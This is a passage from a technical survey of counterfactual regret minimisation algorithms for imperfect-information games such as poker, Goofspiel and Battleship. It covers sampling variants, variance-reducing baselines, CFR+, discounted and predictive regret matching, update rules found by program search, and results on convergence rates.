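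| Game | Histories | Full pass | External sampling | Outcome sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-card poker | 22 million | 28 s | 99 µs | 46 µs |
| Goofspiel | 98 million | 110 s | 150 ms | 150 µs |
| Latent tic-tac-toe | 70 million | 38 s | 70 ms | 62 µs |
| Princess and Monster | 92 million | 120 s | 28 ms | 85 µs |

In the time CFR takes to make one full pass through Goofspiel, a program can run over 700 iterations of external sampling or over 700,000 of outcome sampling. Both sampling methods brought the sum of the two best-response payoffs below 0.5, an exploitability of 0.25 when averaged over the two seats, after visiting only a few million positions, while CFR had to visit 2.5 billion. External sampling beat CFR in all four games, though not by much in latent tic-tac-toe.

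Outcome sampling was the best method in Goofspiel but did worse than CFR in latent tic-tac-toe, probably for two reasons. Latent tic-tac-toe was the longest of the four games, at up to 18 moves, and long games make the weights 1/q(z) large. Partial pruning also helped CFR there. CFR's first pass visited 142 million positions, but later passes visited as few as 5 million, once the players had stopped making obviously bad moves. Lanctot and colleagues could not say in general which properties of a game favour which method.

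They also found that outcome sampling worked well in all four games when it chose a uniformly random action 60% of the time and otherwise followed the current strategy. The bound is tightest when the leaf least likely to be sampled is as likely as possible, so the theory does not explain why favouring likely play helps.

Other rules sometimes work better with sampling than regret matching does. Farina and colleagues compared regret matching with follow-the-regularised-leader, which needs a step size, as Hedge does, using a budget equal to 50 full passes. With external sampling, follow-the-regularised-leader did better in four of five games, clearly so in a pursuit game, but only with the best of four step sizes. With outcome sampling, regret matching was clearly better in two of four games and slightly better in a third.

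### Baselines

Much of the noise in outcome sampling comes from scoring unvisited actions as zero and scaling up the payoff of the visited one. Schmid and colleagues reduce this noise with VR-MCCFR, which keeps a running estimate, or *baseline*, of each action's value and uses the sampled payoff only to correct that estimate.

Davis, Schmid and Bowling (2019), in *Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games*, give the simplest form. Let b(h, a) be the baseline for action a at history h, and q(a) the probability of sampling that action there. Working back up from the sampled leaf, the program sets

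û(h, a) = b(h, a) + [û(ha) − b(h, a)] / q(a) for the sampled action

û(h, a) = b(h, a) for every other action

û(h) = Σ over a of σ(h, a) û(h, a)

where ha is the history after a, and û at a leaf is the payoff. The program multiplies the differences û(h, a) − û(h) by π₋ᵢ(h)/q(h) to get the estimated regrets, with q(h) the probability of sampling h. That factor is 1 at the opening decision in Kuhn poker.

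The three columns show the same outcome-sampling path as before, with queen against king, where Player 1 passes, Player 2 bets and Player 1 calls. The first column uses baselines of zero, the second uses baselines that are all 1/4 too high, and the third uses exact baselines.

| Estimate | Baselines of 0 | 1/4 too high | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 calls | −4 | −2.25 | −2 |
| Player 1 folds | 0 | −0.75 | −1 |
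| Value when facing the bet | −2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Player 2 bets after the pass | −4 | −1.75 | −1.5 |
| Player 2 passes | 0 | −0.75 | −1 |
| Value after the pass | −2 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Player 1 opens with a pass | −4 | −1.5 | −1.25 |
| Player 1 opens with a bet | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Value of the opening | −2 | −0.875 | −0.875 |
| Regret for betting | +2 | +0.625 | +0.375 |

With baselines of zero, the method is plain outcome sampling. If the baselines are exact, it gives the true regret for this deal, 3/8, whichever path the program samples.

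Inaccurate baselines add noise but do not bias the estimates. The program adds b(h, a) and, with probability q(a), subtracts b(h, a)/q(a), so the two terms cancel on average. Therefore, if û(ha) is right on average, so is û(h, a), and the same holds all the way up the tree by induction from the leaves. A bad enough baseline can still make the variance larger than using none.

In Leduc hold'em, Schmid and colleagues used baselines to cut the variance by three orders of magnitude. Plain MCCFR needed about 250 million iterations to match what sampled CFR+ with baselines achieved in one million. CFR+ had never worked well with sampling before, and sampled CFR+ without baselines fell behind plain MCCFR after about ten million iterations. The gain depended on using a separate baseline for each action and passing the corrected values up the tree. Either one alone brought very little improvement.

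VR-MCCFR stores one baseline per action at each information set, so each baseline averages over histories that can have very different values. When Player 1 holds the queen and faces a bet, calling is worth +2 against the jack and −2 against the king. If the two are equally likely, the shared baseline is 0 and does not reduce the variance. Davis and colleagues instead store a baseline for every history, which reduced the variance in Leduc hold'em by a further factor of more than ten.

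For the *predictive baseline* of Davis and colleagues, the program updates the regrets along a path, immediately computes the next strategy, and stores the values that the path would have under it. Davis and colleagues combine this with a scheme that samples the public actions but covers all private cards, as Schmid and colleagues did in their experiments. The strategy below a point can then change only when the program visits that part of the tree, which is also when it updates the baseline. Once the program has sampled every outcome below a history, the baselines there are exact and the value estimates have no variance.

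Even with exact baselines, the choice of which information sets get updated remains random. In the Kuhn example, exact baselines reduce the variance of the regret for betting the queen from 0.69 to 0.03, and the remaining variance arises because Player 1 holds the queen in only a third of deals. The baselines also need memory in proportion to the number of histories, which in hold'em is far larger than the number of information sets.

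### Drawing the cards more evenly

Baselines correct the value of each sample, while *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) changes the order of the samples. With independent draws, some deals come up too often for a while and others not at all, and after N draws the frequencies of the deals differ from their probabilities by about 1/√N.

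In *correlated chance sampling*, each point in the tree where chance acts has its own sequence of numbers, starting with a random number between 0 and 1. On each visit, the program adds 0.618… (the golden ratio minus one) to the current number and drops the whole part. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per outcome, each as wide as that outcome's probability, and picks the outcome whose piece contains the number.

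Suppose one chance move deals both cards in Kuhn poker and φ = 0.1. The first six numbers are 0.100, 0.718, 0.336, 0.954, 0.572 and 0.190, which select deals 1, 5, 3, 6, 4 and 2, so each deal comes up exactly once. Six independent draws would cover all six deals only 1.5% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that, for any φ, the sampled frequencies differ from the true probabilities by at most a constant times log(N + 1)/N.

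They ran this with external sampling against independent draws, for the same number of visited positions.

| Game | Median visits per chance point in 1,000 iterations | Reduction in exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 678 | 28% |
| Leduc hold'em, 6 cards | 27 | 25% |
| Leduc hold'em, 10 cards | 21 | 34% |
| Leduc hold'em, 12 cards | 15 | 19% |
| Flop hold'em, reduced version | 1 | none detected |
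| Four Libratus endgames | 3 to 10 | none detected |

Exploitability falls roughly as 1/√T after T iterations, so a 25% reduction has about the same effect as running 1.8 times as many iterations. The method adds no measurable running time. The gains remained when Li and colleagues added a baseline for the opponent's actions, and also with update rules that give later iterations more weight.

The gains disappear in larger games because the program rarely returns to the same chance point, so it has no sequence of samples there to spread out. In the reduced Flop hold'em, it visited 75% of these points only once. Even with many repeat visits, the gain in Goofspiel was only 4%, which Li and colleagues link to the symmetry of the game's payoffs. Liar's dice showed no gain, although chance acts only at the start, as in Kuhn poker. They describe these patterns as correlations, not as conditions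 that guarantee a gain.

The convergence proof for external sampling does not carry over directly. Past draws influence the strategies, which influence how often the program returns to a chance point and what each outcome is then worth. The next number in the sequence may therefore depend on the values it selects, which can bias the estimate. Li and colleagues bound this bias at a single point but leave open whether the whole method converges. They prove the usual guarantee for a version that draws a new φ before every pass. But a pass reaches each chance point at most once, so this version is the same as independent sampling and has no advantage over it.

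## Faster updates: truncating, discounting and predicting regret

Sampling reduces the computation in each iteration. Programs can also save time by running fewer iterations. Since 2014, small changes to the update rule have cut the number of full passes by a factor of ten or more in many games, while each pass takes almost the same amount of computation as before. These changes affect how the program adds new regrets to the totals, how it turns the totals into a strategy, and how much weight each iteration gets in the average strategy.

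### CFR+

Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, replaced regret matching with *regret matching+* (RM+). RM+ keeps a total Qₜ(a) for each action, which starts at zero and returns to zero whenever it would become negative:

Qₜ(a) = (Qₜ₋₁(a) + rₜ(a))⁺

The next strategy is proportional to these totals. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent plays rock and then scissors, giving regrets of (0, 1, −1) and (2, 0, 1). The RM+ totals are (0, 1, 0) after round 1 and (2, 1, 1) after round 2, so RM+ plays (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) next. Regret matching plays (2/3, 1/3, 0), because the regret of −1 for scissors in round 1 cancels the +1 in round 2. If the opponent then plays paper, RM+ loses 1/4 on average and regret matching loses 2/3.

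Tammelin, Burch and colleagues prove in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* that RM+ has the same regret bound as regret matching, Δ√(|A|T). Resetting a negative total to zero raises it, so Q_T(a) is never smaller than the true regret R_T(a). The strategy is proportional to Q, so the next regrets are at right angles to Q, and the squared-length argument for regret matching applies to Q unchanged.

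The shared bound cannot explain why RM+ is faster in practice. Tammelin and co-authors find a partial explanation in *tracking regret*, which compares the player with plans that may switch actions a few times, rather than with a single fixed action. Suppose the first of two actions has a payoff of 1 and the second has a payoff of 0 for 1,000 rounds, and then the payoffs swap for another 1,000. A plan with one switch earns 2,000. Under regret matching, the second action has a total regret of −999.5 when the payoffs swap and needs 1,000 rounds to become positive, so the player keeps choosing the first action to the end and earns 999.5. Under RM+, the second action starts the second half with a total regret of zero. The player moves to it completely within two rounds and earns about 1,998.

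During a stretch in which such a plan stays with one action, its regret is at most the increase in that action's total Q. Q is not negative when the stretch begins, so the increase is at most Q's value at the end, which is at most Δ√(|A|T). A plan with k − 1 switches has k stretches, so its regret is at most kΔ√(|A|T). Regret matching has no such guarantee, because its totals can be far below zero when a stretch begins. The difference matters in self-play because an action that loses against the opponent's early strategies may be a good one later.

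CFR+ uses RM+ at every information set and updates the players in turn. It also gives iteration t a weight of t in the average strategy. Tammelin's first version could leave out the first d iterations, with weights of max(t − d, 0). The linear weights are safe because no total is ever negative. Since Q₀ = 0, the increases in Q weighted by t add up to

Σₜ t (Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁) = T × Q_T − (Q₁ + … + Q_T₋₁) ≤ T × Q_T

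Each increase is at least as large as the regret in that round, so the weighted regret is also at most T × Q_T. The weights add up to T(T + 1)/2, so the bound on weighted average regret is about twice the ordinary one. With regret matching the totals can be negative, and subtracting a negative total makes the sum larger. In the example with the swap, regret matching ends with almost no ordinary regret for the second action but a linearly weighted average regret of about 0.5 per round. Consistent with this, Tammelin and colleagues found that linear weights make plain CFR worse.

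They compared how many iterations CFR and CFR+ need on small games. They used the two-action game from the first section, with payoffs of 1, 4 and −2, and ten games with 1,000 actions per player and random payoffs.

| Game | Target exploitability | CFR | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions each | 0.001 | 3,539 | 343 |
| 1,000 actions each | 0.001 | 510 | 83 |
| 1,000 actions each | 0.0001 | more than 10,000 | 331 |
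| 1,000 actions each | 0.000001 | more than 10,000 | 4,836 |

On the random games, CFR+ needed 58 times as many iterations to become a thousand times more accurate. At a 1/√T rate, it would have needed a million times as many. CFR+ does not converge this quickly in every game. Brown and Sandholm give a game with two actions per player, and payoffs of 1 and 0.9 in the first row and −0.7 and 1 in the second, on which it converges more slowly than 1/T.

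Tammelin and colleagues tested the changes separately in Rhode Island hold'em. RM+ alone was faster than regret matching, and linear averaging sped it up further. The current strategy of CFR+ also came close to equilibrium, and did so faster than the average strategy of plain CFR. In one-card poker, however, Tammelin had found that the current strategy converged slowly when the deck was small, so averaging is still useful.

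Truncation has a cost. No total is ever below zero in CFR+, so the program gives up the long skips of regret-based pruning.

### Discounting old regrets

RM+ removes old negative regrets but leaves old positive ones in place. In Brown and Sandholm's earlier example with payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000, the first round leaves both good actions with large positive total regrets, so RM+ needs the same 471,407 iterations as regret matching.

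Their first remedy is *linear CFR*, which weights iteration t by t in both the regrets and the average strategy. Iteration t therefore moves the totals as far as t ordinary iterations. Linear CFR settles on the best action after 970 iterations, whose weights add up to about 471,000. Its regret bound is only 2/√3, or about 1.15, times that of plain CFR.

Adding truncation to linear CFR made it worse than either linear CFR or CFR+ in the games Brown and Sandholm tried. They had more success with *discounted CFR* (DCFR), which shrinks the old numbers a little before adding the new ones. After iteration t, the program multiplies

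- positive total regrets by t^α / (t^α + 1),
- negative total regrets by t^β / (t^β + 1),
- the sums for the average strategy by (t / (t + 1))^γ.

Several rules are special cases.

| Rule | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CFR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CFR+ with weights t² in the average | ∞ | −∞ | 2 |
| DCFR, recommended setting | 3/2 | 0 | 2 |
| DCFR, setting for use with pruning | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

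With α = 3/2, the discount on positive regrets soon fades. They are multiplied by 0.97 at iteration 10 and by 0.999 at iteration 100, so the regrets from the first iteration never shrink below about 11% of their original size. In the example with the huge mistake, the recommended setting would therefore need about 52,000 iterations, far fewer than CFR+ but far more than linear CFR.

With β = 0, the program halves negative totals in every iteration, so a total never falls below −2Δ and an action that becomes good recovers within a few iterations. This again allows little pruning. With β = 1/2, an action that loses 1 in every iteration has a total near −√t, so the program can skip its branch for longer as t grows.

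The exploitability bound for the recommended setting is a constant multiple of the bound for CFR. The experiments used the four Libratus endgames described earlier and a five-card version of Goofspiel, and ran for thousands of iterations. Brown and Sandholm consider the results between 100 and 1,000 iterations most relevant because poker programs usually stop in that range.

Linear CFR did best in the two endgames with small pots, where mistakes lose the most. It did poorly in Goofspiel, and in long runs it fell behind CFR+. The recommended DCFR matched or beat CFR+ in all five games. It usually reduced exploitability by a factor of two or three in poker but made no difference in Goofspiel. Setting negative totals to zero instead of halving them worked about as well overall but occasionally caused a spike in exploitability that took many iterations to disappear. The setting for use with pruning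 matched the recommended one in poker but was noticeably worse in Goofspiel.

Linear weights also combine well with sampling, unlike the changes in CFR+. Brown and Sandholm divided a run of external sampling into periods of ten million visited positions. At the end of the nth period, the program multiplied all its totals by n/(n + 1). This method beat ordinary external sampling in both endgames they tested, more clearly in the one where mistakes cost more.

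### Regret matching as online optimisation

RM+ began as a heuristic for avoiding large negative regrets. *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) shows that both RM+ and regret matching follow from standard methods of online optimisation, the study of repeated decisions with changing payoffs.

Farina and co-authors start from Blackwell's procedure, in which the player chooses a direction θ with no negative entries to define a boundary, then plays θ scaled so that its entries add up to 1. They treat the choice of θ as a separate online problem with a payoff of θₜ · rₜ in round t. The right-angle property makes this payoff zero in every round, while the best fixed θ of length at most 1 would have earned ‖R_T⁺‖. The regret in this problem is therefore ‖R_T⁺‖, the length of the vector of positive regrets, so any bound on it also bounds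 the player's actual regret.

*Follow-the-regularised-leader* picks the θ that would have earned the most over all past rounds, minus a penalty for its length. *Online mirror descent* considers only the latest round and penalises the distance from the previous θ. With a step size η, the two rules are

θₜ₊₁ = the θ ≥ 0 that maximises θ · Rₜ − ‖θ‖²/(2η), which is ηRₜ⁺

θₜ₊₁ = the θ ≥ 0 that maximises θ · rₜ − ‖θ − θₜ‖²/(2η), which is (θₜ + ηrₜ)⁺

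The first is η times the positive totals of regret matching. The second, starting from θ = 0, is η times the totals of RM+. Scaling the entries to add up to 1 removes η, so neither rule has a step size to tune, even though the methods behind them do. The truncation in RM+ comes from mirror descent, which starts each round from the previous θ, where no entry is negative. Follow-the-regularised-leader instead uses the full totals in every round, including the negative ones.

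When Farina and co-authors had earlier applied follow-the-regularised-leader and online mirror descent directly to the players' strategies, follow-the-regularised-leader seemed to do better. Mirror descent does better when the methods are used to choose the half-space boundary in Blackwell approachability, where it yields RM+, which is much faster than the regret matching that follow-the-regularised-leader yields.

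### Predicting the next payoff

Both methods have *predictive* versions that use a guess of the next payoffs. Let vₜ be the guess for the next vector of regrets. *Predictive regret matching+* plays in proportion to

(Qₜ₋₁ + vₜ)⁺

and then updates Q with the regrets that actually occur, so a wrong guess affects one strategy but never enters the totals. The usual guess is that the next payoffs will equal the last ones, which makes vₜ the regrets of the previous round.

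The methods' general bound says that, for any step size η, regret is at most

1/(2η) + η Σₜ ‖rₜ − vₜ‖²

The strategies are the same for every η, so the bound holds even for the best η, which the program never needs to know. This gives a regret of at most

√2 × √( Σₜ ‖rₜ − vₜ‖² )

The regret bound depends on how wrong the guesses are, not on how large the payoffs are. It is zero if every guess is exact.

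In the rock-paper-scissors example, after rock and scissors the rules choose the following strategies for round 3.

| Rule | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret matching | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| RM+ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Linear and discounted regret matching | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Predictive RM+ | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |

Predictive RM+ adds the regrets from round 2 a second time, which raises the weight of rock, the best reply if the opponent plays scissors again.

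*Predictive CFR+* (PCFR+) uses this rule at every information set, with alternating updates and weights of t² in the average strategy. Using the guess requires only one extra truncation per update. Farina and colleagues compared PCFR+ with CFR+, linear CFR and DCFR on 18 games.

| Game | Result for PCFR+ |
|---|---|
| Battleship and a pursuit game | 1,000 to 1,000,000 times lower exploitability than the others after 500 iterations, and about 10¹⁰ times lower after 2,000 |
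| Goofspiel | 3 to 10 times lower than the others |
| Kuhn poker | fastest |
| Liar's dice | about equal to DCFR |
| Leduc hold'em | slightly faster than CFR+, slower than DCFR |
| Libratus river endgame | about equal to CFR+, slower than DCFR |

The method did better in games where its predictions were more accurate. In Battleship and the pursuit game, the predictions soon became extremely accurate. The average error was about 10⁻⁵ in Goofspiel and 10⁻³ in the river endgame.

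DCFR was the fastest method in Leduc hold'em and the river endgame, but it was usually slower than CFR+ outside poker. Brown and Sandholm had found that averaging with weights of t² speeds up CFR+, but four of their five games were poker endgames. Farina and colleagues found that it helped CFR+ in poker and liar's dice and hurt it in every other game they tested. A ranking of update rules based only on poker therefore does not carry over to other games.

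PCFR+ gives the guess its full weight. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested a version that halves it. They chose one half because it is the only factor that satisfies a condition they use to prove fast convergence with alternating updates. On 15 benchmark games, this version reached a given exploitability sooner than PCFR+ in most comparisons, whether measured in iterations or running time.

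### Schedules for the discounts

DCFR keeps α, β and γ fixed for the whole run. *Dynamic DCFR* (Xu et al., 2024) instead trains a reinforcement-learning agent on four small games to choose the three exponents during a run, within a range from −5 to 5. The training took 24 hours on 200 processor cores, and the program also has to run the agent while it solves a new game.

Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm (2024), in *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules*, replaced the agent with three straight lines. At iteration t of a run of n iterations, the exponents are

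α = 1 + 3t/n, β = −1 − 2t/n, γ = 30 − 5t/n

A second version starts γ at 15 instead of 30. The program must know n in advance, but it needs no training and changes to fewer than 15 lines of code. The exponent γ matters most. Zhang and co-authors argue that earlier methods give too much weight to the rough strategies from the start of a run. With γ = 2, the factor (t/(t + 1))^γ rises above 0.9 after 19 iterations. In a run of 1,000 iterations, the schedule that starts at 30 takes 272 iterations to reach that level.

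The effect on the average strategy is drastic. If a player's own probability of reaching an information set stays the same throughout the run, half of the total weight falls on these iterations:

| Weighting of the average strategy | Iterations that carry half the weight |
|---|---|
| Equal weights (CFR) | last 50% |
| Weights of t (CFR+) | last 29% |
| Weights of t² (DCFR, PCFR+) | last 21% |
| Schedule from 30 | last 2.6% |

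With this schedule, the output is close to an average of the last few dozen strategies in a run of 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues used the same weights in their tests and found that this average closely follows the current strategy and is usually less exploitable.

The worst-case bound gets worse as γ grows. For DCFR with this schedule, it contains the factor 30 + 1 = 31 and is about 14 times the bound for the recommended DCFR. Yet in tests on ten benchmark games with 1,000 iterations each, scheduled DCFR had an exploitability about 1,000 times lower than Dynamic DCFR's (geometric mean). PCFR+ with the same schedule for γ beat the best earlier method by 12.5 orders of magnitude on average. This figure mostly reflects games such as Battleship, in which exploitability keeps falling exponentially to levels far below any practical need.

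Discounting again works better than prediction in poker. In Leduc hold'em, in a larger version of it, and in liar's dice with six-sided dice, scheduled DCFR was more than ten times as accurate as scheduled PCFR+. The schedules also beat DCFR and Dynamic DCFR on two no-limit hold'em endgames, but Zhang and colleagues did not run the predictive methods on those.

The method lowers γ during the run. Keeping γ fixed at 30 gave higher exploitability in both games used for this test. The paper does not claim that its linear schedules are optimal, and it notes that in some games the method's advantage shrinks as the game grows, which game-specific tuning might correct.

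### Update rules found by program search

In February 2026, Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to search for new update rules, in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites code, and the system keeps the versions that do better on an automatic test.

The search could change three functions, one for each step at the start of this section: updating the regret totals, turning the totals into a strategy, and adding the strategy to the average. It started from CFR+. In each round, the system picked a good existing version and asked the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to modify it to reduce exploitability. It then ran the new version and scored it by its final exploitability on four games: three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc hold'em, four-card Goofspiel and liar's dice with five-sided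 dice.

The search produced *volatility-adaptive discounted CFR* (VAD-CFR), which discounts positive and negative regrets differently, as DCFR does, and lowers both exponents when recent regrets have been large. It increases each new positive regret by 10% and never lets a regret total fall below −20. To choose a strategy, it adds a guess based on the latest regrets to the totals and raises the results to the power 1.5. It leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average strategy.

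Li and co-authors compared the rule with seven existing methods, including DCFR, PCFR+ and the scheduled PCFR+, on the four games used in the search and fourteen others. After 1,000 iterations, the rule ranked in the top three in all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability in 15.

They removed the mechanisms one at a time to find out which were responsible. The table shows how many times higher exploitability became in a typical game after each removal.

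| Removed mechanism | Four games used in the search | Fourteen other games |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the first 500 iterations | 180,000 | 100 |
| Guess and the power 1.5 | 11,000,000 | 8 |
| Separate discount for negative regrets | 16,000 | 12 |
| 10% increase for positive regrets | 9 | 1.6 |
| Adjustment to recent regrets | 7 | 1.1 |

The mechanism that gave the rule its name made almost no difference in games outside the search. Li and co-authors therefore kept only the first three mechanisms and fixed their settings, which gave a much shorter rule called *WOP-CFR*, for "warm-started optimistic predictive". Its total regret is

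Rₜ(a) = dₜ Rₜ₋₁(a) + rₜ(a)

where dₜ is the DCFR discount with α = 1.5 and β = −0.1. The next strategy is proportional to

[ (dₜ Rₜ(a) + rₜ(a) / (1 + t/100))⁺ ]^1.5

so the guess has its full weight at first and half its weight after 100 iterations. From iteration 500 on, the average has weights of t². On the search games, the exploitability of WOP-CFR was about six times as high as that of VAD-CFR, but on the other fourteen it was about 1.3 times lower.

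None of the three mechanisms is entirely new. Tammelin's first version of CFR+ already delayed averaging, and the other two come from DCFR and PCFR+. The search found a combination and settings that nobody had tried. The 500 iterations left out of the average are half of the 1,000 that every candidate ran during the search, so a much longer or shorter run might need a different number.

Eleven of the fourteen new games are other versions of poker, Goofspiel or liar's dice, so the test is weaker than it first appears. Only Colonel Blotto, a game of dividing troops between battlefields, and two versions of Battleship belong to new families. The largest game has 347,810 information sets, compared with more than 10¹⁴ in limit hold'em. Li and colleagues note that their results come from a single run of the search and that neither rule has been proved to converge.

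### Which rule leads in 2026

No rule is best everywhere, and the published comparisons do not all include the same methods. They support the following choices.

| Kind of game | Leading rule |
|---|---|
| Large two-player poker games, full passes | DCFR with the schedule from 30 |
| Poker with sampled passes | linear discounting with external sampling |
| Battleship, pursuit games, Goofspiel, Colonel Blotto | PCFR+ with the schedule from 30, or its variant with a halved guess |
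| Small games of mixed kinds, 1,000 iterations | VAD-CFR or WOP-CFR |

The first choice rests on two comparisons. DCFR beat PCFR+ on a river endgame, and the schedule then improved on DCFR in two endgames. For the second choice, Brown and Sandholm compared linear discounting only with ordinary external sampling, and did not include baselines. In the third group, VAD-CFR is a close competitor to PCFR+, since it beat scheduled PCFR+ in most of the games that Li and colleagues tried. They did not test scheduled DCFR, so it is unclear whether the rules from program search would also perform best in poker.

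## What is proved about convergence faster than the square-root rate

The bounds given so far shrink in proportion to 1/√T, but programs often converge much faster, and CFR+ beat even 1/T on the large random games. Since 2023, researchers have proved a 1/T rate for several close relatives of RM+ and predictive RM+, but not for the versions that most programs run.

A theorem may bound the exploitability of the average strategies (*average-iterate* convergence), of the best pair of strategies from any single iteration (*best-iterate*), or of the latest pair (*last-iterate*). Most of the results cover only *matrix games*, in which each player chooses once and a single table gives the payoffs. If the average weights all iterations equally, 1/T is the best possible rate in general, so the faster progress of weighted averages and latest strategies needs a separate explanation.

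### Regret bounded by variation in the payoffs

In a matrix game, Player 1's payoffs in iteration t are the entries of Ayₜ. If Player 2's strategy changes slowly, so do these payoffs, and a learner that expects the last payoffs to recur is nearly right. In 2015, Syrgkanis and co-authors introduced a condition that exploits this, *regret bounded by variation in utilities* (RVU). A learner satisfies it if there are positive constants α, β and γ such that, whatever payoffs arrive,

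R₁ ≤ α + β Σₜ ‖Ayₜ − Ayₜ₋₁‖² − γ Σₜ ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖²

Let c be the largest factor by which the matrix A can lengthen a vector. The β term in Player 1's bound is then at most βc² Σ ‖yₜ − yₜ₋₁‖², and Player 2's bound contains −γ Σ ‖yₜ − yₜ₋₁‖² to set against it. The same holds with the players exchanged, so adding the two bounds gives

R₁ + R₂ ≤ 2α − (γ − βc²) Σₜ ( ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖² + ‖yₜ − yₜ₋₁‖² )

If γ ≥ βc², the sum of the regrets is at most 2α for any T. The exploitability of the average strategies is (R₁ + R₂)/(2T), so it is at most α/T. Optimistic gradient descent and optimistic Hedge satisfy the RVU condition with β proportional to the step size and γ inversely proportional to it, so a small enough step size ensures γ ≥ βc².

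The inequality also limits how much the strategies can move. R₁ + R₂ is never negative, so if γ > βc², the squared movements add up to at most 2α/(γ − βc²) over the whole run. In at least one of T iterations, the strategies therefore move by order 1/√T or less. For many learners, neither player can gain much by deviating from strategies that hardly move, so the best iterate converges at a rate of 1/√T.

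### Why the strategies can jump

RM+ does not satisfy the RVU condition, because a tiny regret can change its strategy completely when its regret totals are tiny. In this two-action example, the totals and the first action's advantage over the second are in millionths.

| Round | Strategy | Advantage of the first action | Totals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | +2 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 1) |
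| 3 | (1/2, 1/2) | −2 | (0, 2) |
| 4 | (0, 1) | +2 | (2, 2) |
| 5 | (1/2, 1/2) | +4 | (4, 0) |
| 6 | (1, 0) | −4 | (4, 4) |

The advantages double every two rounds and stay below 1 for 40 rounds. The player shifts half the probability from one action to the other in each of those rounds, so the squared movements add up to about 20. If the second action always pays 0, the squared changes in the payoffs add up to less than 2. Starting from smaller advantages allows any number of these shifts without raising that limit, so the right-hand side of the RVU bound can be made arbitrarily low, while the regret stays above a fixed level because the payoffs themselves add up to a bounded amount. No fixed constants α, β and γ can therefore make the bound hold for all such sequences. In 2023, Farina and co-authors built sequences of this kind against both RM+ and predictive RM+, as Nguyen and colleagues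 describe.

In plain RM+, the vector of totals never gets shorter. The new regrets are at right angles to it, so adding them can only lengthen it, and resetting negative entries to zero does not undo this. In predictive RM+, the vector can get shorter. Suppose the totals are (1, 1) and the guess for the next regrets is (1, −1). Predictive RM+ then plays only the first action. If the guess is right and the first action's payoff is 2 higher than the second's, the new regrets are (0, −2) and the totals become (1, 0). The length falls from 1.41 to 1 even though the player guessed correctly and chose the better action.

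The effect occurs in self-play in a matrix game with three actions per player, where the rows of player 1's payoff matrix are (3, 0, −3), (0, 3, −4) and (0, 0, 1). When both players use predictive RM+ and update simultaneously, one player's regret becomes negative and that player's totals shrink. According to Zhang and colleagues, the shrinking makes this player's strategy unstable, which makes the other player's payoffs harder to predict. In numerical tests, the average strategies then converge only at the 1/√T rate.

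### Keeping the regret vector long

Farina and co-authors fixed predictive RM+ by *smoothing*, which keeps the totals away from zero so that the strategy cannot change abruptly. Smoothing gives the 1/T rate, but it needs a parameter that depends on the size of the payoffs and slows the method down in practice. Another fix, the *extragradient* step, improves the guess. The program computes trial strategies for both players, evaluates the payoffs against them, and uses these payoffs as the guess for the real update. This takes four multiplications by the payoff matrix per iteration instead of two.

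Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the guess so that the vector of totals keeps its length. They add the guessed payoffs to the totals, then subtract from every entry the number that keeps the length the same once negative entries are reset to zero. Suppose the totals are (3, 4), with length 5, and the guessed payoffs are (2, 0). The sum is (5, 4), and subtracting 1 from both entries gives (4, 3), which also has length 5. The player then plays the two actions with probabilities 4/7 and 3/7.

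This update has the same effect as dividing the guess into tiny pieces and feeding them to RM+ one after another. Each piece moves the vector of totals in a direction perpendicular to it, so the vector turns without getting longer. The update therefore has the same regret bound as RM+, but with the errors of the guesses in place of the regrets.

The negative term that RVU requires arises because the totals overstate the player's true regret. In the example, the update subtracts 1 from each entry, as if the player had earned 1 on average while gradually moving from (3/7, 4/7) to (4/7, 3/7). But the player uses the final strategy from the start. If the guess is correct, the player earns 2 × 4/7 = 8/7, so the totals overstate the true regret by 1/7. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with n actions, the overstatement is at least 1/(2n) times the length of the totals times the squared distance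 between the two strategies. The length never shrinks during the run, so the factor multiplying the squared distance never shrinks either.

With extragradient steps, the method has an average-iterate rate of 1/T and a best-iterate rate of 1/√T in matrix games. It is scale-invariant and needs no tuning. Zhang and colleagues left open whether the extragradient steps are necessary. Nguyen and colleagues report that Sullins and Kash (2026) proved the same two rates without extragradient steps, for both simultaneous and alternating updates. The constants in these bounds depend on the game in ways that nobody has worked out, so the bounds cannot be used to predict how many iterations a given game needs.

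### From one table to a game tree

The argument for matrix games relies on R₁ + R₂ never being negative. But in CFR, the regrets can be negative at some information sets and positive at others. Zhang and colleagues use the exact formula for a player's total regret against a fixed strategy, which weights each local regret by the fixed strategy's own reach probability. If the fixed strategies form an equilibrium, the weighted sum over both players' information sets cannot be negative.

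The 1/T theorem for CFR assumes an equilibrium in which each player's own actions reach all of that player's information sets with positive probability. An information set that the equilibrium never reaches has zero weight in the sum of regrets, so the sum loses the negative term that would offset jumps in its learner's strategy, even though those jumps still change the other learners' payoffs.

Kuhn poker satisfies the assumption. Player 2 acts only once, and Player 1's own actions reach every decision as long as Player 1 sometimes checks the king. The assumption fails if, in every equilibrium, a player always folds some hand at a point where staying in would mean having to act again. This is almost certainly true of Hold'em, the game for which CFR was developed, so the theorem does not apply there. Where it does apply, every local regret stays below a constant, which grows as the smallest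 reach probability in the equilibrium shrinks.

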